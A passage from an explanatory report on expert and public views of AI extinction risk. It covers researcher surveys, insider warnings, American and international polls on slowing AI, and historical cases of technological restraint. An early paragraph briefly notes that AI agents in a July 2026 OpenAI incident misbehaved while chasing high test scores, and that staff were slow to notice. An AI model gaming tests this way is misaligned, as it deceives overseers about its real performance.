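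Kapoor and Narayanan argue that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain, and rest on too little evidence, for governments to base policy on them. The 750,000-fold difference between estimates given as percentages and as odds strongly supports that view. But it doesn't settle what governments should do, because carrying on as before also implies a judgement about the risk.

Some beliefs in the "tool" cluster have held up better than others. In Field's survey, 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, but in the Cybernews poll 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. About a third of Field's respondents believed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, but that helps less if staff are as slow to notice the misbehavior as OpenAI's were in July 2026. The claim that future AI will have no drives of its own has held up better, since the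 agents in that incident were mostly trying to get high test scores.

Grace and colleagues also found that 55% of the 671 researchers they asked in 2023 thought people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify which concerns, which may explain the apparent conflict with the researchers' own risk estimates. A researcher could dismiss newspaper stories about killer robots and still see a 5% chance of losing control of AI in some other way.

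### What insiders say and do

Frontier companies have published less in recent years at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so its surveys probably underrepresent the companies' staff. Public statements by those staff are therefore a useful addition, though they come only from people willing to speak.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off September's wave of warnings. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar warnings from people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the days that followed.

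Several AI researchers have put numbers on the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. His estimate is much more worrying than the typical researcher's 10%, which has no time limit and includes disempowerment. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, though the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate and companies don't slow down together. *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. These estimates cover different outcomes over different periods, so averaging them would be meaningless.

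Coxon's resignation shows that he was sincere, because he gave up his job, but he could still be wrong. Hubinger works full time on preventing the outcome he fears, and people who find the problem urgent are more likely to choose such work. Palisade Research's website From Inside relies on insiders who volunteer their testimony, and staff who think the risk is negligible have little reason to come forward.

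But concern inside the companies began before the headlines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. The company researchers may have known more about what their models could do, or they may have absorbed their colleagues' expectations. Many of the 25 worried most about the concentration of power and about progress speeding up out of public view.

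Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, has an explanation for why most insiders who think their work might kill everyone keep doing it. He says senior people at the companies see themselves as the good side and believe matters would be worse if they stopped. Irving rejects this argument for racing, and says the companies describe the problem as one of coordination when each of them could stop alone. It is therefore hard to infer from employees staying that they feel safe, or from their leaving that the danger is close.

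About 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed the employees' letter of July 2026, which asked for an effort to develop ways of pacing AI. These shares are based on approximate headcounts, but the gap between Anthropic and the others is probably too wide for headcount errors to explain. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it probably attracted more people who were already worried.

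Nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign, but this doesn't mean they disagreed. Some work in sales or administration, some may not have seen the letter, and others may have feared for their careers or preferred to raise their concerns internally. Signing was also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the letter didn't ask the companies to stop anything. The count shows that organised support for pacing extends well beyond a handful of dissidents, but not what the majority thinks.

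### Experts and the public

Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's overall effect. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, released a survey comparing more than 5,000 adults from its regular panel with over 1,000 people who had published work on AI, all living in the United States. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

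Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar gap, but the experts were much more pessimistic. They collected answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and kept responses from 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 77% thought its future effect would be. Among practitioners, the figures were 46% and 51%. Over half of the public respondents and a fifth of the practitioners saw no net benefit from AI in any of the areas listed, such as healthcare and research.

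The two studies sampled different kinds of experts, so comparing them can't show whether experts turned against AI between 2024 and 2025. Pew's experts were all in the United States and had published on AI, while Loakman and Lin's were a small group of volunteers, mostly in Europe, who rated their own knowledge. Nearly a third of Loakman and Lin's public sample worked in technology, so that group wasn't typical either. Both studies found a gap between experts and the public, which makes the gap more credible than either study's exact percentages.

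According to Portfolio, the public also expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute compared. The median expert thought generative AI, which produces text and images, would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The median expert still expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. A member of the public can therefore dislike AI without expecting anything like superintelligence, and a researcher can expect AI to transform the world for the better while allowing a 10% chance that it ends in disaster.

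Experts also have more to gain from AI. Loakman and Lin raise this as a possible reason for the gap in views on copyright, where 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public would let companies train models on protected work without the owner's consent. Practitioners' pay and careers may depend on fast progress, while many people outside the field see AI mainly as a threat to their jobs.

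## How far does the public share the concern?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and far more of them would welcome a slowdown than oppose one. Only a minority want to stop AI development, though, and voters rank AI well below the cost of living. Much of the unease seems to come from fear for jobs and fear of losing control of the machines. People in many other countries are less worried.

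### Four polls in September 2026

In the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, four pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI, each in a different way.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, keep the present pace 14%, speed up 5% |
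| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | Slowing AI down would be a good thing 55%, a bad thing 13%, not sure or no answer 32% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Most favoured slowing down; very few wanted a complete stop |

AP-NORC is a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its interviewers reached people online and by telephone through a probability-based panel, whose members NORC chooses at random (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

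A person can think AI is developing too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) confuses the two views. It says 70% of people under 30 thought the technology should be slowed, but AP-NORC had asked them about its speed. Reuters/Ipsos did ask about slowing AI down, and supporters outnumbered opponents by about four to one. The remaining third weren't sure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, even though 69% of the sample had followed the news about the companies' calls.

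A national Quinnipiac University poll on AI offered four answers, and the two most cautious together drew 77%, according to El Balad's Arabic report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The 30% who chose to stop were choosing a stop that would end once someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. People can favour that and still want AI to exist, so the result is compatible with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which found very few people in favour of stopping AI completely.

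### Has concern grown?

Polls already showed widespread concern in 2023. That May, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). That summer, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for caution with AI. Vox reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

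Those questions differ from the ones pollsters asked in 2026, so they can't show a trend. Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, 55% did (Bloomberg Law, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, Fox News found 63% extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

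Public concern seems to have grown little over the summer of 2026. In late September, after the OpenAI break-in and Coxon's resignation, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good, slightly fewer than in March. The only sign of a recent rise is in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where the share who think AI is bad for society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance.

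Results on the speed of AI progress are similar, although they come from different pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans held that view in February 2026. In May, the figure was 71% in a YouGov poll for The Economist, described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's 64% came four months later. The Pew and AP-NORC figures are less alike than they look, because 16% of Pew's sample said they weren't sure. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, about 75% said AI was advancing too quickly.

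### Party and age

Concern about AI differed little between Republicans and Democrats in two YouGov surveys. In the first, reported by the radio station WIOD (*Poll*, 2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In the second, at the end of May 2026, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

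By late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was advancing too fast, a gap of 22 points. President Trump had spent the month rejecting calls for a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the pollsters and their methods also differ, and a CBS News poll a week earlier found that views did not closely follow party. A majority of Republicans shared the concern in every poll here that gives a figure for them.

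The pattern by age is less clear because it reverses between polls. In AP-NORC's poll, 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over said AI was moving too fast. In another Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, Baby Boomers were the most cautious by a wide margin. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 91% of them wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of Millennials and 74% of Generation Z.

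Young people may have changed their minds, but this is a guess because the older polls asked about different things. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, worry among voters under 30 had risen by 13 points in two years, almost twice the overall increase. A March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut the number of jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic. People starting their careers have more reason than pensioners to fear for entry-level work.

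### Other countries

Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, but Faverio and Kikuchi note that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. American polls alone are therefore not enough to show that the public in general wants to slow AI down.

The polling company Ipsos surveys 32 countries each year for its AI Monitor. The 2026 edition found that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common, and increasingly felt by the same people (Ipsos, 2026). Among those under 35, an average of 56% were excited and 52% were nervous. Opinions shifted sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, but have changed little since, despite major changes in the technology.

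Australian opinion looks closer to American opinion. Almost two thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast, according to Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). In its summary, the campaign also says that most Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46%.

Evidence for India and China is weaker. Google paid Ipsos to survey about 21,000 adults in 21 countries in the autumn of 2025, with roughly 1,000 each in India, Britain, Germany, France and others. The survey was conducted online, which can represent Britain fairly well but leaves out the hundreds of millions of people in India who are not online. Pew's 25-country survey did not include China, the country that dominates American arguments about the pace of AI.

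Pew also asked people in those 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States and China have the most power over frontier AI, but fewer people trusted either of them to regulate it than trusted the EU.

### Do campaigners get the answers they want?

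Organisations that want AI to slow down have paid for some of the most quoted polls. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commissioned one a few weeks before it published its 2025 statement against superintelligence. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October (FLI, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The headline result was that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable (FLI, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025).

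The 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is proven safe. The institute reports the two groups separately for expert-level AI, which 40% would allow on that condition and 17% would never allow. Few people would choose to develop a dangerous technology before it is safe, and those who agree on that principle could still disagree completely about what counts as proof.

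FLI also reports that only 5% of Americans support the "status quo", its label for the answer that companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible". When Quinnipiac offered the current pace as an answer in September 2026, 14% chose it and another 5% wanted to go faster. In AP-NORC's poll, 27% thought the pace was about right.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% were in favour, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% were against. Data for Progress released the results a day after Coxon resigned, so the warnings that followed can't explain them.

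The main difference from Quinnipiac's result is in the number of answers on offer.

| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, autumn 2025 | For or against an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
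| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the present pace, or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Around two thirds of people support a halt when they can only say yes or no, but less than a third do when they can also choose to slow down. Some of the difference may come from the year between FLI's poll and Quinnipiac's, or from the strictness of "proven safe". But it suggests that many people who say they support a pause mainly want more caution and would settle for less than a pause. Data for Progress also asked about two policies in one question, so its 68% doesn't show how many people would support the permanent ban alone.

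Sponsors don't always distort a poll's results. In December 2025 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, asked 1,800 registered voters whether they agreed that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities". Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 69% agreed, though people who haven't thought about a subject often agree with statements put to them. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults, in more neutral words, whether AI would increase, decrease or have no impact on the number of jobs, and 65% said decrease. The biased format made little difference on a subject where most people already had an opinion.

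Campaigners aren't the only ones who ask loaded questions. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Axios Harris asked people to choose between companies that take AI slowly to get it right and companies that rush and risk mistakes. It isn't surprising that 77% chose the slower companies, since the other option included a risk of mistakes.

The AI Policy Institute (2026) instead explains a policy before asking about it. In a June 2026 question about government testing of AI models, it told people that the tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and then presented the arguments. Explaining the policy can produce more informed answers, but most voters will never hear it described this way. Such a poll measures what people might think after a campaign, which is useful to campaigners but may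 tell legislators little about what voters think now.

### Safety and the race with China

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. When pollsters ask Americans to choose between safety and staying ahead of other countries, most choose safety. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

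Yet most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China. The poll did not require them to give anything up in return. A person can want the country to be ahead of China and also want safety to come first.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should take priority over staying in the lead, and 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China, according to El Balad. At least half of the sample must have said both. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten respondents to an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with slightly fewer than half for competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give competition a high priority.

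So the preference for safety is real, but the polls show little about what people would give up for it. A slowdown that also bound China would satisfy nearly everyone who holds both views, but one by American companies alone would force them to choose. The shares above don't show how many would still support it if told that China had refused to join. The Reuters/Ipsos results hint that some would hesitate, since at least 18% of the sample put safe development ahead of the American lead without calling a slowdown a good thing.

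### Extinction or jobs?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, only 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Concern may have grown between the two polls, but "potentially threaten" is also much weaker than "cause the end of", since a person can worry about a threat while expecting humanity to survive it. In 2023, more than 70% of voters in both parties already agreed that AI could "someday pose a threat" to human existence, so agreement with the weaker claim predates the recent warnings.

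The public also pictures the danger differently from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. AI researchers also put misuse first. Gallup (2026) found that Americans still think AI does worse than people at every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving a car and giving financial and medical advice, though the gap has narrowed. People who think this are unlikely to be worried mainly because they believe AI has already surpassed them.

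Fear for jobs is at least as widespread. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, and 7% said it would increase the number. In June, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). This fear was spread fairly evenly by age, gender and education. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released 14 months earlier, found that people expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers did not think their own would disappear. Both results can be true, because people can worry about losing a job without expecting to, and households often have more than one worker.

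CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that fear for jobs is especially strong among those who want the government to restrict AI. The fear may not cause the support for restriction, since general pessimism could lead people to both.

The timing somewhat supports the jobs explanation. If fear of rogue machines were behind most of the answers, the July break-in and the September warnings should have raised the share who think AI is moving too fast, but they apparently didn't. Expectations about jobs have been just as steady. YouGov found no significant change in them between September 2025 and February 2026.

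But fear of losing control is also old and widespread. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 67% that it would have unpredictable consequences people could not control. In AP-NORC's poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. Some people have both worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and then brought up the killer robots of *Terminator*.

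The mixture of reasons matters for policy, because a halt to training more powerful models would do little for a person whose employer is replacing staff with existing ones. Someone who answers "too fast" for that reason may want protection at work much more than a limit on research.

### Does hearing the argument change minds?

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89.

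Eighty-nine people twice estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges each time. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This exaggerates the effect, because 54 people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The average, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

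| How much people knew beforehand | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, although the groups had started with similar ones. Participants rated their own knowledge, and only two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, so the last row is very weak evidence that knowledge makes people resistant to the argument. It makes sense that people who had already heard the argument learned less from hearing it again, and well-informed participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also mostly kept their original estimates.

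The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. People who attend an evening talk with such a title are mostly interested or worried already. Some may also have felt they should give the answer the speaker hoped for. Forty people who answered the first survey did not complete the second, and they may have included those who liked the talk least.

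The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change in opinion came from the arguments and how much from spending an hour thinking about extinction. An audience that heard an equally good speaker argue against a slowdown might have moved just as far the other way. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear the case for a slowdown, the case against, both or neither, then ask about the policy again some weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi used random assignment but measured beliefs about harm, which can change without changing anyone's view of a slowdown.

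### Why worried people keep using AI

Public use of AI and worry about it have both risen. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of American adults who use AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never use it fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% over the same period. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have now used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

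One reason is that people judge the AI tools they use separately from the technology as a whole. In the CBS News poll, more workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. The Rutgers researchers found that people are much less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she uses AI to create assignments but is deeply concerned about its effect on children.

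People also gain little by abstaining from AI. One person who gives up a chatbot loses the convenience and does nothing to slow OpenAI or Google down, and a worker who refuses to use AI may fall behind colleagues who don't. The companies make the same argument against slowing down alone. Heavy use of AI is therefore poor evidence that people are happy with its pace, just as driving to work doesn't show that someone opposes limits on car exhaust.

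### How much it matters to voters

An opinion can be widespread and still have little influence on how people vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll that asked 1,119 adults, between 8 and 12 October 2026, which issues were among the most important to their vote in November. The economy came first with 85%, followed by the cost of living (84%), health care (69%), the war with Iran (64%) and AI (35%). Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in a Pew poll that month called the economy very important to their vote.

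Still, 35% is a large share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, and some people express concern about AI through other issues. NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy* reports that half of Americans told Pew they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. A larger share, 72%, opposed building an AI data centre in their community in the September Quinnipiac poll, and 30% of registered voters told Gallup in October that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote. People who object to data centres because of noise and electricity prices may have no view about superintelligence, so campaigners for a slowdown can't assume they are supporters.

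Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to choose. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In July, 51% of adults had told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67% have little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI, and 59% have as little confidence that companies will develop it responsibly.

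Many people still want the government to try to regulate AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% said the government had done too little on regulation and 8% said it had done too much, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Among Democrats, 77% said it had done too little, compared with 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 30% would stop development.

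## Can a society steer a technology, and when is delay worth its cost?

Most Americans would welcome slower progress in AI, but a society may not be able to slow a technology on purpose, and the delay might do more harm than good. Philosophers and economists studied both problems long before ChatGPT, mostly with other technologies in mind.

### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". In one of his examples, a British Royal Commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time exhaust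 fumes and traffic jams were an obvious problem, people had built whole suburbs around the car.

Legal scholars add the pacing problem, the tendency of laws to fall behind the technology they govern. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), both difficulties apply to generative AI, because many of its risks became apparent only after companies had released it widely. AI is easier to correct than a road network in one respect, because a company can quickly withdraw or retrain its own model, although nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Superintelligence would be the extreme case, since people might learn that it was dangerous only when they could no longer correct it.

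*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He advised decision-makers to expect mistakes, prefer technologies that are easy to correct, and keep looking for evidence that they were wrong. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma much more often than they engage deeply with his work. Without his advice, people who want a pause can quote the half of the dilemma about entrenchment, and their opponents can quote the half about ignorance. His advice favours whatever is easier to reverse, so it counts against releasing the most powerful models for anyone to download, and also against a ban that nobody could lift.

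### Choosing what comes first

In the early 2000s the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, in which society tries to delay dangerous technologies and hasten the ones that protect against them, so that the protection arrives first. Policymakers only have to judge which of two technologies should come sooner, not predict everything each will do. They might want fast vaccine production before cheap tools for engineering viruses, for instance. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start over attackers, was a small-scale example.

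Many technologies are hard to steer because they both protect and endanger people. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people. An advance in alignment can therefore speed up the AI race, even if it was meant to make AI safer.

Some people think all such efforts are pointless because whatever can be built will be built. Bostrom accepts a mild version of this view, conjecturing that if technological development continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. That still leaves room to choose the order and timing, which is all that differential development requires. History is a fair test of the stronger claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long.

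### Three attempts at restraint

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. Researchers had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another. The group feared that bacteria carrying new toxin genes, resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses might escape and spread. The moratorium had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows scientists observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They still advised against the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as the danger came to seem smaller than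 scientists had feared.

The moratorium on gene splicing worked and ended on schedule, and AI campaigners admire it. The Future of Life Institute held its own conference on AI principles at Asilomar in 2017. As with AI, the people who understood the technology best raised the alarm before any accident. But most of these biologists depended on public grants, so one agency could enforce the rules, and there was hardly any industry to resist them. Competition still soon strained the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the agency had not yet certified. Frontier AI companies raise their own money and are already racing one another.

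The Montreal Protocol restrained an established industry. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade. Members later agreed to a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere detected illegal emissions. They traced much of them to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

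The protocol is also a good example of Collingridge's advice. Governments signed it before scientists had settled what caused the hole over Antarctica, started with a modest cut, and scheduled reviews so that they could tighten the limits. A small number of companies produced most CFCs, just as a small number develop most frontier AI. But chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, while nobody has a safe product that would provide the promised benefits of superintelligence. No country lost a military advantage by giving up CFCs, either.

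A treaty without inspectors may not stop its members from cheating, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. It opened for signature in 1972, and more than 180 countries have joined its ban on developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

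The Biological Weapons Convention was only a partial failure, because most countries have apparently kept to it and none openly defends having such weapons. Armies find germs hard to control, which makes them less tempting than AI and may have helped the convention. Bans on biological weapons and on AI are similarly hard to verify, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and the same chips can run permitted or forbidden AI. Training a frontier model needs a large data centre, which is harder to hide than a laboratory, but a ban would still have to overcome distrust between rival countries.

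The Montreal Protocol shows that restraint can last. But the three cases suggest that restraint is much easier when a substitute exists, cheating is visible and staying out of the agreement is expensive. AI has no substitute, though cheating may be visible, and governments that control the supply of chips could make staying out expensive.

### Why learning can justify going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector, such as schools, banks or newspapers, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, but nobody knows in advance whether it will. If it does, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. The paper's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw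 even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

In this model, no news is good news. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, in which case the disaster has about a 10% chance of striking each year. After ten quiet years, the probability that a disaster is coming falls to about 8%, and after twenty years to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology when

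*yearly gain from switching > probability that a disaster is coming × its yearly chance of striking × chance of being unable to switch back × total loss if that happens.*

The sectors with the least potential for harm should therefore adopt the technology first. Riskier ones should follow as the probability of disaster falls, so adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later. Unregulated companies will adopt it too fast if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where those aren't possible, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

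Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster can deserve slower adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that a new technology produces a quarter more than the old one, which improves by 2% a year, and that people discount future income by 5% a year. There is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it has a 10% chance of striking each year. The chance of being unable to switch back is 50%. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, adopting it is worthwhile wherever the damage after a disaster would be less than about 1.27 times the sector's output. If it improves by 4% a year, the limit is only 1.13. A more powerful technology does more damage when people can't get rid of it. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them.

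The result depends on the assumption that damage grows in step with the technology's power. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. This is doubtful for AI, because people have often discovered its problems by using it. The model describes how a technology spreads through the economy, so it applies more directly to whether schools should use chatbots than to whether a company should build a superintelligence.

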